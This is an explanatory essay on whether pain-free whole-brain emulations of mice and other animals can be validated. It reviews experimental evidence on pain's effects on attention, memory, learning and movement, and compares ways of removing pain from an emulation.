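Premise 1 requires a comparison with the original but doesn't specify the original's state. Validation is always for a stated purpose, and that purpose may not require comparison with a normal animal. Jebeile and Barberousse note that some statistical models used in life insurance count as valid because they predict accurately, even though nobody expects them to explain anything. An emulation must meet a higher standard, since it must also reproduce the original's mechanism, but that standard still depends on its purpose. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, also ties an emulation's success criteria to its intended use. If the purpose is to predict how mice behave on painkillers, researchers should compare the emulation with a mouse on painkillers rather than a normal mouse.

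*The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) suggests destroying part of a brain-inspired program and comparing the result with brain function in mental illness or after brain injury. This is only a proposal, and it concerns software designed with reference to the brain, which need not copy any individual. But it shows that a comparison can be informative when neither the software nor the brain is intact. Giving a mouse and its emulation equivalent pain relief and then comparing them would apply the same idea.

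*The whole brain architecture approach* also describes a method that compares the software's static structure with a reference description of the brain. Researchers could similarly check an emulated mouse's wiring against the scan. A modification that blocks signals without deleting connections would not affect the result. But the check would be incomplete, because wiring alone does not determine what a brain does.

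Relaxing premise 1 changes what a match can establish, but premise 5 still holds. If an emulation behaves like a mouse on painkillers, that is evidence that it is a good copy of a mouse on painkillers, but it leaves open whether the emulation would resemble the same mouse without them.

A pain-free emulation of a normal mouse is inaccurate by definition, because an emulation must run the original's internal dynamics and this one has lost some of them. The argument against validation is instead that researchers cannot find out how accurate the emulation is in other respects.

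Modellers also often lack the comparison they would most like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually turn to simulations where data are sparse and experiments may be out of reach for practical or ethical reasons. Observation alone cannot justify everything they infer. Some compare parts of a simulation with whatever experiments are available. If one missing comparison made validation impossible, few simulations of complicated systems could count as valid.

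### Whether a modification could keep pain's effects

Premise 3 would fail if researchers could remove pain and leave its effects in place. A programmer might delete the emulated mouse's pain signals and add a rule that makes it turn back on 40% of trials anyway. This would remove the difference in behavior by replacing part of the copied mechanism with an imitation, much as a fitted controller allowed a worm's wiring to make a fly's body walk. The emulation would behave like the original on the floor, but that would not be evidence about the circuits the programmer bypassed.

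Alternatively, the programmer could keep the whole pain mechanism and change only whatever makes pain feel bad. Nobody knows what that is, or whether it can be separated from the rest. Sandberg urged caution because an emulation that works the same way as the original might have the same experiences. So the more of pain's workings a modification preserves, the less reason there is to believe it has removed the pain. A modification that changed nothing measurable would be ideal for validation, but it would give no assurance that the emulated mouse had stopped suffering.

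### How many tests pain affects

Premise 2 is hard to deny if it means that pain affects some of what animals do. But the strong conclusion requires that pain affect every test, which is much less plausible. Even some responses to a painful stimulus may not depend on its unpleasantness. Hopkin reports in *Targeting Certain Brain Cells Can Switch Off Pain* that when researchers silenced the "unpleasantness" cells in mice, the mice still withdrew from a poke but made no effort to avoid the place where it happened. If researchers silenced the counterparts of those cells in an emulation, they might still be able to compare its withdrawal with a normal mouse's, though not its avoidance.

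A healthy mouse watching moving stripes is presumably not in pain, so a modification that only blocked pain signals would not change its emulation's score. Any mismatch between the emulation and the original would then point to an error in the copy. This would not hold for a mouse with an arthritic hip, which might be in pain whatever it was doing, or for a modification that also made the emulated mouse drowsy.

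If a shock before the scan taught the original to avoid a corner of its cage, the lesson left traces in its brain, and an accurate scan should copy them. The emulation may then avoid the corner without feeling pain. However, it cannot learn anything new from pain. This may make no difference in a one-minute vision test, but a month in a cage with a mouse that bites would teach the original things the emulation would not learn. The longer a test runs, the more such differences can accumulate, even if the emulation was a perfect copy at the start.

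Knowing that pain affects only some tests is not much help if nobody knows which ones. Any mismatch might then be due to removing pain, and researchers would be in much the same position as if the strong conclusion were true. They can reduce this uncertainty by finding out which of a living animal's scores change when it gets pain relief. If pain affects only a few kinds of behaviour, they can validate most of the emulation without pain.

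## What pain contributes to attention, learning, choice and movement

Psychologists usually study the effects of pain by comparing healthy volunteers' scores on a task with and without a painful stimulus, such as heat or an electric shock. The difference gives a rough idea of how much removing pain would change a perfect emulation's score. The clearest experiments on learning and choice are on rats, mice and bees. Pain strongly affects what an animal later avoids, but its effects on attention are mostly small and its effects on movement are inconsistent.

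### Interrupted attention

A pianist who burns her fingers on an oven shelf stops thinking about tomorrow's concert. Eccleston and Crombez (1999), in *Pain Demands Attention*, argue that pain interrupts people in this way to prompt them to escape. The strength of the interruption depends on the pain, such as how threatening it seems, and on the situation, such as how emotionally aroused the person already is. Eccleston adds in *The Psychologist* that pain sets off movement and provides new information about the threat. If this account is right, researchers could not correct an emulation's score by subtracting a fixed amount for the missing pain, because the same pinch would disrupt a mouse more in some situations than in others.

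The interruption is also brief. In *The disruptive nature of pain*, Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues gave volunteers an electrical pain stimulus and played tones at different moments during and after it. The disruption was greatest for tones played 100 milliseconds after the pain began. A test that averages an animal's performance over several minutes could easily miss such an effect.

*Does experimentally induced pain affect attention?* (Gong, Fan and Luo, 2019) pooled eight studies that measured healthy people's reaction times with and without pain. It distinguished alerting (staying ready for a signal), orienting (moving attention to a place) and executive attention (resolving a conflict, as in the Stroop test).

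| Kind of attention | Studies | Change in reaction time during pain (ms) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alerting | 2 | +9.0 | 4.0 to 14.1 |
| Orienting, cue on the target's side | 5 | −7.0 | −14.4 to 0.3 |
| Orienting, cue on the other side | 5 | +7.1 | −0.7 to 14.9 |
| Executive | 2 | −4.7 | −68.9 to 59.5 |

In the orienting studies, a cue appeared on one side of a screen, followed by a target on the same side or the other. In four of the five studies, the cue had become a signal for pain. Such a cue seems to hold people's attention, so they respond slightly faster to a target on the same side and slightly slower to one on the other side.

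These effects are tiny and the evidence for them is weak. Gong and colleagues judged all eight studies to have a high risk of bias. Even the alerting result, which looks the most reliable, rests on seven comparisons from two studies. Six apparently come from one study, which reported its volunteers' fastest, middle and slowest reactions at two levels of pain. Counting the same people several times would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

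We can learn almost nothing from the result for executive attention, because it is compatible with pain slowing people by 60 milliseconds or speeding them up by 69. In one of the two studies behind it, the researchers grouped volunteers by whether pain slowed them down or sped them up, so some of the difference between the groups may be chance. But if people really do differ in this way, an average near zero is a poor guide to how pain affects the one person an emulation copies.

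People can also protect one task from pain at the expense of another. In *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, Keogh, Moore and colleagues (2013) asked 62 adults to prepare a simulated breakfast and solve word puzzles on a computer, half of them while feeling painful heat. Pain did not affect performance on the main part of either task, but those in pain did worse on a secondary task they had to keep up while making breakfast, an effect that scoring only the breakfast would have missed.

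Comparing an emulation with its original at moments when the original isn't in pain may not be enough, because a painful session may also affect performance between pains. In *Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain* (2015), Sinke, Schmidt and colleagues had 34 volunteers watch a rapid stream of letters and count how often a target letter appeared. In one session the volunteers received painful heat for 2 seconds at a time, and in the other for 18 seconds. They performed worse in the session with long pains, even on trials without any painful heat. The volunteers had expected the long pains to disrupt them more, so expectation may have been part of the cause.

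### Memory for what happened during pain

The effect on memory is larger. *The effects of experimental pain on episodic memory and its top-down modulation* (Kaur, Bingel and colleagues, 2024) combined eight studies from the researchers' own laboratory, with 247 healthy participants in total. Participants sorted pictures into living and non-living things, and some of the pictures came with a painful stimulus. Afterwards, in a surprise test, they tried to pick out the pictures they had seen from a mix of old and new ones.

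The researchers measured recognition with an index from signal detection theory,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where the hit rate is the share of old pictures that someone correctly calls old, the false alarm rate is the share of new pictures that they wrongly call old, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and near-perfect recognition gives about 3. The average was 1.12 for pictures without pain and 0.90 for pictures with it. For illustration, someone who wrongly calls 30% of new pictures old would have to recognise about 72% of the old ones to score 1.12 and about 65% to score 0.90. The effect was 0.70 standard deviations, but with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.29 it could be anything from slight to very large.

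Pain made almost no difference to how well participants sorted the pictures. They sorted 90.0% correctly with pain and 90.3% without, and their reaction times did not differ reliably. An accurate pain-free emulation in the same session would match its original at sorting the pictures but remember more of them afterward, which would count against its fidelity.

In *The impact of pain on memory*, Forkmann, Dobischat and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 55 people who had chronic migraine, 59 with chronic back pain and 59 healthy volunteers. The healthy group appears to be the same as in one of the eight studies that Kaur and colleagues pooled, since the numbers of men and women and the sites of stimulation match. The patients' results are new, however, and pain impaired their memory about as much as it did the healthy group's. For the back-pain patients, $d'$ fell from 1.00 to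 0.86 with pain in the back and to 0.88 with pain in the forehead. Across all groups, people sorted the pictures about 60 milliseconds faster during pain than without it, and just as accurately.

The faster sorting doesn't fit well with the common assumption that pain and other mental tasks compete for the same limited resources, which Buhle and Wager (2010) describe in *Performance-dependent inhibition of pain by an executive working memory task*. If this competition were pain's only effect, people in pain should have sorted the pictures more slowly or made more mistakes. Perhaps pain made them hurry, leaving less time to take in each picture, but the experiments do not settle this.

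Kaur and colleagues also caution that the memory loss may not be specific to pain. They compared painful stimulation with no stimulation, so a loud noise or a strong but painless tap might have had a similar effect. If so, an emulation that still felt the stimulus on its arm without the pain might remember the pictures as poorly as the original.

Pain disrupts other kinds of memory less. In *The effect of pain on reference memory for duration*, people memorised the length of a stimulus while feeling mild pain in one experiment and stronger pain in another. Pain had no consistent effect on their answers in a test immediately afterwards. *A pilot longitudinal study of decrease in cognitive functions*, which studied women with painful periods, found almost the reverse of the laboratory pattern. On their most painful day, the women did much worse on a test of withholding responses, by 1.2 standard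 deviations, and slightly worse at producing words. Their scores for remembering items or repeating digits backwards did not change significantly. Period pain lasts for hours, whereas most of the laboratory pains lasted 2.5 seconds, so the effects of one kind of pain may not reliably predict the effects of another.

### Pain as a teaching signal

Animals learn from pain to avoid whatever preceded it. In a simple model of this, $V$ is how good or bad an animal expects an event to be, $r$ is how good or bad it turns out to be, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly the expectation changes. After each trial the animal updates its expectation:

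$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V).$$

Suppose a mouse hears a tone before each painful shock. It has no expectation at first, so $V = 0$. Let the pain have a value of $r = -1$ and let $\alpha = 0.2$. (These numbers are an illustration.)

| Trial | $V$ before the shock | Surprise, $r - V$ | $V$ after the shock |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.488 |

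Each shock surprises the mouse less than the one before, and its expectation $V$ approaches −1. If a modification holds the pain signal at 0, the surprise on the first trial is $0 - 0 = 0$, so $V$ stays at 0 however many shocks follow. The emulated mouse may hear the tone perfectly well, but it never learns to fear it.

People can also learn from pain relief. *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* (Zhang, Mano and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning models to study how people learn to control lasting pain. An emulation that never hurts has no relief to learn from, so it may not discover that resting an injured leg helps.

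A signal need not be painful to drive learning. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) describes training a robot to move using two signals. A nociceptive signal gave the learning program extra information about the robot's state, and a punishment signal served as a negative reward $r$. In an emulation, information about damage might also be separable from the negative value that drives learning. If so, removing one would affect learning differently from removing the other.

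In rats, learning to avoid a painful place depends partly on the anterior cingulate cortex, which neuroscientists link to how bad pain feels. In *The affective component of pain in rodents*, Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001) described the existing evidence for this link as indirect. In their own experiment, they injected formalin, an irritant, into a hind paw. Animals normally come to avoid a place where this has happened to them, but damage to the anterior cingulate prevents this avoidance, according to *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus*.

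Later experiments briefly silenced the region instead of destroying it. *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion* reports an experiment in which rats were given a protein that silences neurons when light shines on them. During training, the rats received a noxious stimulus in one chamber while light silenced their anterior cingulate, and a harmless stimulus in another chamber with the light off. Afterward, they did not tend to avoid the chamber where they had received the noxious stimulus. The silencing did not affect how freely they moved, so sluggishness does not explain the result.

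*Anterior cingulate cortex regulates pain catastrophizing-like behaviors in rats* reports a control for the possibility that the light itself changed the rats' behaviour, for example by warming the brain. Some rats had a fluorescent protein in place of the silencing one. They received the same light and kept avoiding the chamber where a stiff filament had poked them.

Activating the region can also create a fear without any painful stimulus. *Pavlovian fear memory induced by activation in the anterior cingulate cortex* describes an experiment in which researchers sounded a tone while injecting mice with a drug that excites the anterior cingulate. The mice froze when they heard the tone one day later, and again after three days. The experiment used only five mice, but its result fits with the silencing experiments. Together they suggest that activity in this region can act as the negative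 $r$ in the learning rule.

The anterior cingulate isn't the only source of a signal that teaches an animal to avoid pain. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* describes an experiment with electric shocks to the feet, in which damage to the anterior cingulate did not impair long-term avoidance, although it had with formalin. The paper's explanation is that the region may matter for only some kinds of pain. Silencing it in an emulated mouse might therefore stop the mouse learning from an inflamed paw but not from a shock.

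Fruit flies also learn from harm. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* describes flies that still avoided an odour 24 hours after it was paired once with an electric shock. The whole-brain fly model of Shiu and colleagues couldn't have learned this even with every damage signal intact, because its connection strengths never change. Removing pain can therefore stop an emulation from learning this way only if its connections change with experience.

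### Weighing pain against reward

An animal that has learned to expect pain in a place may still go there if the reward is good enough. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55 °C. The feeders had colour markings and contained sugar solutions of different strengths. When the unheated feeders held very sweet solution, the bees avoided the heated ones. As the researchers made the unheated solution weaker, the bees fed from the heated feeders more often.

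The bees relied on the colours they had learned, so they were weighing heat against sugar in the brain rather than just recoiling from a hot surface. This shows that damage signals influence their choices, though it doesn't prove that they felt pain. An emulated bee without those signals would therefore choose differently, whether or not real bees feel anything.

How differently it chose would depend on the rewards. Suppose the sugar in the heated feeder is worth $R_h$ to a bee, the sugar in the unheated feeder is worth $R_u$, and the heat costs the bee $c$. It should choose the heated feeder if

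$$R_h - R_u > c.$$

An emulation that doesn't mind heat has $c = 0$, so it chooses the heated feeder whenever the sugar there is better. The choices below use invented values, with $c = 3$ for an emulation that does mind heat.

| Heated feeder ($R_h$) | Unheated feeder ($R_u$) | Original's choice | Pain-free emulation's choice |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | Unheated | Unheated |
| 8 | 6 | Unheated | Heated |
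| 8 | 3 | Heated | Heated |

A model bee with an aversion to heat and one without it choose differently only when the heated feeder is better, but not by enough to outweigh the aversion. Real bees shift their preferences gradually instead of switching at a threshold, but the difference should still be greatest when the choice is difficult. A laboratory that offered only easy choices could remove an emulated animal's aversion to heat and see no change in its behaviour.

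Harm to one animal can influence the choices of others. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes how a honeybee attacked by a predator at a food source returns to the hive and stops other bees from dancing to advertise that source. If attacks did not hurt in an emulated colony, bees that had never met a predator would also fly to different places.

### Movement and force

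Some of pain's effects on movement are easy to see. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, researchers touched one of each bee's antennae with a 65 °C probe. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe groomed theirs. An emulated bee without damage signals would presumably groom both antennae equally.

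Pain also changes how people use the muscles they keep using. *Contralateral Thermal Pain and Naturally Occurring Muscle Pain Have Different Effects* (O'Malley, Mangin and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people had to maintain a set force. During pain, the force fluctuated more and the muscles shared the load differently. The task tended to feel more effortful, and people gave up sooner. A researcher who measured only the average force might see no difference between a person in pain and one without it.

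Researchers often use transcranial magnetic stimulation to study how pain affects the brain's control of muscles. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and the size of the twitch shows how readily signals pass from the cortex to the muscle. *Central Post-Stroke Pain* reports a meta-analysis by Burns and colleagues, who found smaller responses while people had acute muscle pain. They suggest that the brain inhibits movement to prevent further injury.

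*The effect of experimental and clinical musculoskeletal pain*, another meta-analysis, also found this inhibition during experimental pain. Responses varied more among people with painful musculoskeletal disorders, perhaps because each had adapted to the pain differently. Neither kind of pain had much effect on the H-reflex, a muscle response that passes through the spinal cord without involving the brain. Comparing this reflex in an emulation and its original might therefore be fair even if only the original was in pain.

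Individual experiments disagree more than the meta-analyses suggest. In the sham-treatment condition of *Prolonged Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation to Demonstrate a Larger Analgesia*, pain from capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, reduced the muscle responses by roughly a sixth to a quarter. But *Effect of Cutaneous Heat Pain on Corticospinal Excitability of the Tibialis Anterior* lists earlier studies in which pain decreased the responses, increased them or had no effect, and finds no consensus. *Corticomotor Responses to Experimental, Acute, and Chronic Lower Limb Pain* describes three studies in which researchers caused pain in one leg and found no significant change in the muscle responses of the other. Experiments on learning new movements also conflict, with pain disrupting learning in some and improving it in others.

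To study how pain affects the force people choose, O'Malley and colleagues asked 40 young adults to squeeze a handgrip repeatedly with an effort that felt constant, either light or strong. During some squeezes, the other arm received painful heat, and during others, harmless warmth. People squeezed harder during the painful heat, although the researchers had predicted that it would weaken their grip.

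Peak force was lower when the working muscles hurt more. It fell by 0.45 newtons for each extra point of muscle pain on a 100-point scale, so a 20-point rise corresponded to a loss of 9 newtons, a little less than the weight of a litre of water. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for heat pain because the researchers did not control the muscle pain. It developed as people squeezed, along with fatigue, which may explain some of the loss. Removing pain would not necessarily make an emulation stronger than its original, because an emulated participant in this experiment would probably have squeezed less hard without the heat pain in the other arm.

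### What the scan keeps and how the copy drifts

Many of these effects end soon after the pain does. Someone whose grip changes because the other arm hurts will presumably squeeze normally once the pain stops. Other effects last longer. The volunteers remembered fewer pictures after the shocks had ended, and the rats avoided a chamber where nothing was hurting them any more. An accurate scan would copy these lasting effects, so an emulation would have them even if it could not feel pain.

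An emulation could inherit considerable effects of past pain even after its own pain is removed. *The role of dispositional mindfulness in the fear-avoidance model of pain* describes how someone who dwells on a pain and feels helpless about it may come to fear it. They avoid activities that might bring it on, fall out of practice, and can end up depressed and in worse pain. If researchers scanned such a person and removed the emulation's pain, it might still refuse to bend its back, like someone whose back has only just stopped hurting.

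An expectation of pain copied from the original animal could make it look as if the modification had failed. *Rate and Temporal Coding Mechanisms in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes neurons that fired more before an expected pain, but only in rats that had learned to avoid it. A copy of one of these rats might show the same activity on hearing the warning tone, although no pain would follow. Researchers checking the anterior cingulate for signs of suffering could mistake this expectation for pain, though they could not rule out that the expectation itself was distressing.

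Under the learning rule, the emulation should also drift away from its original. Suppose researchers scan the mouse after its third shock, when $V = -0.488$, then give tones and shocks to both the emulation and a living mouse with the same history, standing in for the original. The living mouse still has $r = -1$, so it becomes more afraid of the tone. The emulation has $r = 0$. It expects pain and gets none, so each trial removes a fifth of its remaining fear.

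| Shocks since the scan | $V$ in the living mouse | $V$ in the pain-free emulation | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.488 | −0.488 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.590 | −0.390 | 0.200 |
| 3 | −0.738 | −0.250 | 0.488 |
| 10 | −0.945 | −0.052 | 0.893 |

After $n$ shocks, the gap is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^n,$$

whatever the mouse had learned before the scan. It depends only on the learning rate and on how many painful events there have been since. If neither mouse received any more shocks, both would have $r = 0$ and their fear of the tone would fade at the same rate. Running time therefore matters mainly because a longer run gives the original more chances to get hurt.

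In this model, the gap for a single tone can never exceed 1, but each new hazard adds another gap. These differences also lead to others. A mouse that has learned to avoid a hot feeder looks for food elsewhere, while its emulation keeps returning to the feeder, so they have different experiences even of things that don't hurt. People born unable to feel pain typically accumulate injuries, and an emulated body could too if the simulation models damage. An emulation with a damaged leg would then walk differently even if its brain had been copied without errors.

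Nobody has yet measured this kind of drift in an emulation. Real fears don't follow such a simple rule, partly because an animal can unlearn a fear only by meeting what it fears. If an emulated mouse inherits a fear of one corner and never goes there, it can't learn that the corner no longer hurts. It may then keep avoiding the corner for as long as a living mouse would, even though it can no longer feel pain.

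## What each way of removing pain changes besides pain

Researchers could try at least four ways of stopping an emulated mouse from feeling pain. They could keep harmful stimuli out of its simulated world, cut the damage signals sent to its brain, silence the brain cells that make pain unpleasant, or simulate a painkilling drug. These changes affect different parts of the model, so they interfere with different tests.

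| Modification | What changes in the model | What should survive | Which tests become uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping out harmful stimuli | The simulated surroundings and body | Responses to harmless stimuli | Anything that involves injury or painful heat or cold |
| Cutting nociceptive input | Nerve fibres or their connections | Sight, hearing and most touch; withdrawal reflexes if the cut is above the spinal cord | Responses to damage, and to anything else the same fibres report |
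| Silencing cells that carry unpleasantness | The firing of chosen brain cells | Detection of the stimulus and withdrawal reflexes | Escape, avoidance and anything else those cells influence |
| Simulating an analgesic | Receptors and their effects, or firing rates directly | Depends on the drug and the dose | Responses to pain, and anything else the drug affects |

### A world without harmful stimuli

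Changing the simulated surroundings requires no change to the emulated brain. A programmer could keep every surface in the cage between 17 and 42 °C, remove sharp objects and leave out mice that bite. *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2019) treats anything colder or hotter than these limits as noxious to mice. If a living mouse has an equally mild cage, changes to the emulated brain can't explain a difference between the mouse and the emulation. But tests in this cage reveal very little about how accurately the scan copied the pain circuits.

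Mild surroundings may not prevent pain either. Corder and colleagues recorded neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, in mice before and after injuring a nerve in the leg. They touched each mouse's paw with a filament that pressed with only 0.07 grams of force. After the injury, the response to this touch among the neurons that respond to painful stimuli grew by 291%, while in uninjured mice it fell by 38%. The injured mice also tried to escape from the touch. An emulation of such a mouse might find its bedding painful. To prevent this, the programmer would have to change the emulated nervous system as well as the cage.

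### Cutting the signals that report damage

Signals about damage reach the brain by several routes, which Bowen (2020) traces in *Parabrachial and central amygdala circuits for affective nociceptive processing*. Some neurons in the spinal cord project to the thalamus, which passes signals on to the somatosensory cortex. Others project to the parabrachial nucleus, a group of cells in the brainstem with connections to the amygdala and hypothalamus. Signals from the internal organs travel along the vagus nerve and also reach the parabrachial nucleus. In the classical view Bowen describes, the route through the thalamus conveys what the stimulus is, and the parabrachial route conveys how strong and how bad it is.

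If this is right, an emulation without the route through the thalamus might be unable to locate a burn but still find it awful. Corder and colleagues cite studies in which impairing the somatosensory cortex made harmful stimuli harder to locate and describe, but no less aversive. The route through the thalamus may be the smaller of the two. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* gives an estimate that, in the cat, 6,000 spinal neurons project to the parabrachial nucleus and 1,500 to the thalamus. Cutting only the projections to the thalamus would leave four-fifths of these projections intact.

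The position of the cut also determines which reactions survive. If a programmer silenced the pain receptors in an emulated pianist's skin, her hand would stay on a hot oven shelf. If the cut were above the spinal cord, her hand would still pull back, but no damage signal would reach her brain. A cut above the parabrachial nucleus, a part of the brainstem, might also spare escape behavior. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, this nucleus can trigger escape from a noxious stimulus without higher brain regions. An emulated mouse might therefore run off a hot floor even though no damage signal had reached its amygdala or cortex, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the cut had failed.

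The vagus nerve is harder to cut without affecting more than pain. It is a major source of input to parabrachial neurons that respond to illness and fullness as well as pain, so removing all its signals would probably change how the emulated mouse eats. Cutting input from the body also cannot stop pain that begins in the brain, as happens in some people after a stroke. A flawed scan might cause similar damage in an emulation.

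### Silencing parabrachial neurons

A programmer could instead leave the input alone and silence cells that help make it unpleasant. One candidate is a set of parabrachial neurons that contain calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP), a signalling molecule. *Elucidating an Affective Pain Circuit That Creates a Threat Memory* (Han, Soleiman and colleagues, 2015) showed that these neurons relay pain signals to the central amygdala. Silencing them in mice blocked responses to pain and prevented the mice from forming a memory of the threat. Stimulating them with light produced defensive behaviour and a threat memory.

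The same neurons suppress appetite. Carter, Soden and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic identification of a neural circuit that suppresses appetite*, injected mice with lithium chloride, which mimics food poisoning, or a bacterial substance that mimics infection. Both injections reduce appetite. After each, CGRP neurons made up more than 80% of the recently active cells in the relevant part of the nucleus. The researchers gave these neurons an engineered receptor that quietens them in response to a particular drug. In brain slices, the drug cut their firing to about 25% of its normal rate. Healthy mice on the drug ate as much as before, even over four days, but the injections suppressed their appetite less.

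A laboratory could easily miss a side effect like this. An emulated mouse with silenced CGRP neurons should eat like its original while both are healthy, and the difference would appear only when both are ill. A week of normal meals therefore would not show that the modification had no effect on appetite.

Campos, Bowen and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of danger by parabrachial CGRP neurons*, found that most CGRP neurons in the parabrachial nucleus respond to shock, heat and itch. The neurons go quiet while a mouse eats and become active as it gets full. They also respond to unfamiliar food and to a tone that the mouse has learned to associate with shocks. Silencing them made mice less wary of new food and less afraid of the tone. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* found that mice also need CGRP neurons to learn from a looming shape overhead,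 which frightens them without hurting them. An emulation without these neurons might therefore learn from neither a predator's bite nor its shadow.

The evidence that CGRP neurons are involved in pain has changed. Carter and colleagues found few active CGRP neurons after pinching mice's tails, and concluded that the neurons do not respond to adverse conditions in general. They had looked for a protein that neurons make after being active. Campos and colleagues later detected responses by measuring calcium in single neurons during each stimulus. Perhaps a short burst of activity raises calcium but produces little of the protein. A team relying on the earlier result would have had no reason to silence these neurons to prevent pain.

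CGRP neurons also affect heart rate. In *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), stimulating them 30 times a second made mice freeze within about half a second and slowed their hearts markedly after about 22 seconds. Stimulating them 15 times a second sped up their hearts instead. Silencing these neurons could therefore raise or lower an emulation's heart rate, depending on how active the neurons would otherwise have been.

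A programmer could intervene more precisely in an emulation by deleting the connections from CGRP neurons to one region and keeping the others. Bowen and colleagues stimulated these connections separately in mice. The mice froze most, about 40% of the time, when the stimulated connections led to part of the thalamus or part of the hypothalamus. Stimulating those to the front of the central amygdala sped up the heart and breathing. Stimulating several sets together caused profound freezing and a slow heartbeat, which stimulating any single set did not. Researchers therefore couldn't predict what deleting one set would do just from the effects of stimulating it alone.

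Deleting the peptide from the model would do much less than silencing the neurons. *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* reports that mice without the peptide keep many normal reactions to danger. The neurons can still signal with glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. In the slices that Carter and colleagues studied, drugs that block glutamate receptors stopped the neurons from exciting cells in the amygdala.

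### Silencing an ensemble in the amygdala

Corder and colleagues looked for a more selective target in the basolateral amygdala, another part of the same region. They watched its neurons through miniature microscopes attached to the heads of nine mice while applying heat, cold and pin pricks to the animals' paws. About 24% of the active neurons responded to at least one of these painful stimuli. The researchers called these neurons the nociceptive ensemble.

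In other mice, they pricked a paw and used a genetic technique to put an inhibitory receptor into the neurons that became active. When they later silenced those neurons, the mice paid less attention to a hurt paw and tried to escape less often, but they withdrew the paw as usual. The researchers also put mice for an hour on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Mice with these neurons working soon learned to avoid both ends, while mice with the neurons silenced visited the ends more often and stayed longer.

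Silencing this ensemble seems to have milder side effects than silencing CGRP neurons. The mice spent a normal amount of time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, which anxious mice avoid. They still learned to prefer sugar solution to water, although they found it more rewarding than usual when it was new. An emulation with the ensemble silenced should therefore be comparable with a normal mouse on tests of anxiety as well as withdrawal, though perhaps not when it first tastes sugar.

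Silencing the ensemble may also make tests of responses to other unpleasant things unreliable. Only a quarter of its neurons, about 6% of all those recorded, responded to painful stimuli and nothing else. Others also responded to repulsive smells, bitter tastes, loud noise or puffs of air. Silencing the whole ensemble might make an emulated mouse more willing to drink something bitter, and researchers could mistake this for an error in its sense of taste. Silencing only the pain-specific quarter might avoid this, but might also leave more of the pain.

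Finding the ensemble in an emulation would be difficult. Its neurons lie among others that respond to rewards, and Corder and colleagues identified them by hurting the mice. Hurting the emulation would cause the kind of experience that researchers want to remove. They could instead record the original's amygdala during painful stimuli and match the recorded neurons to the scan, but they would have to do this shortly before the original died, because many neurons seem to join or leave the ensemble over time. Corder and colleagues found that 24% of neurons responded to painful stimuli in a single session, while 11% of those tracked across days kept their responses for more than a week, although the two percentages are of different groups of neurons.

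There is some evidence that this silencing would remove the feeling and not just the behaviour. Corder and colleagues cite rare cases in which people with damage to the basolateral amygdala could still detect painful stimuli and tell them apart, but did not find them unpleasant. However, the researchers do not think the ensemble accounts for the whole experience of pain.

### Simulated drugs and missing receptors

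Morphine relieves pain mainly by binding to mu-opioid receptors. The bound receptors make the neurons that carry them less active and weaken some of those neurons' signals to other neurons. To simulate this, a model needs a counterpart of the receptors, and the fly model of Shiu and colleagues has none.

The simplest way to add a drug to that model would be to let it lower each neuron's voltage:

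$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}) - a_i s}{T_{\text{mbr}}}, \qquad s = \frac{C}{C + K}.$$

Here $C$ is the drug's concentration, $K$ is the concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors, and $s$ is the share of receptors it occupies. The number $a_i$ is how far the drug lowers neuron $i$'s voltage when it occupies all of that neuron's receptors. It is zero for a neuron without receptors.

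Suppose (with invented numbers) that a neuron fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest, and that a painful stimulus provides a steady input of 9 millivolts. If $a_i$ is 6 and the drug occupies half the receptors, the drug subtracts 3 millivolts, so the voltage rises by only 6 and the neuron does not fire. A stronger stimulus that provides 12 millivolts would still make it fire. If $a_i$ is 0, the drug has no effect on the neuron at any dose.

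The modeller therefore needs a value of $a_i$ for every neuron, which the wiring diagram does not include. To model the drug's effect on synapses, they would also need a value for each affected connection. The brain also has delta- and kappa-opioid receptors. *Excitatory Synaptic Transmission Is Differentially Modulated by Opioid Receptors* found that the three types have different effects on signals travelling from the claustrum, another brain region, to the anterior cingulate cortex.

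A modeller could avoid simulating receptors by changing firing rates directly, for example by halving the rate of every neuron thought to be sensitive to opioids. A gene therapy for mice provides some support for this. In *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (preprint 2024, later published in *Nature*), Oswell and colleagues found neurons in the anterior cingulate whose activity reflects pain behaviour and changes under morphine. They then used a gene therapy to put an inhibitory receptor into opioid-sensitive cingulate neurons, which let them quieten these neurons without an opioid. This reproduced morphine's relief of chronic nerve pain. Penn Medicine, where some of the researchers work, compares the therapy to a volume knob that turns down only pain.

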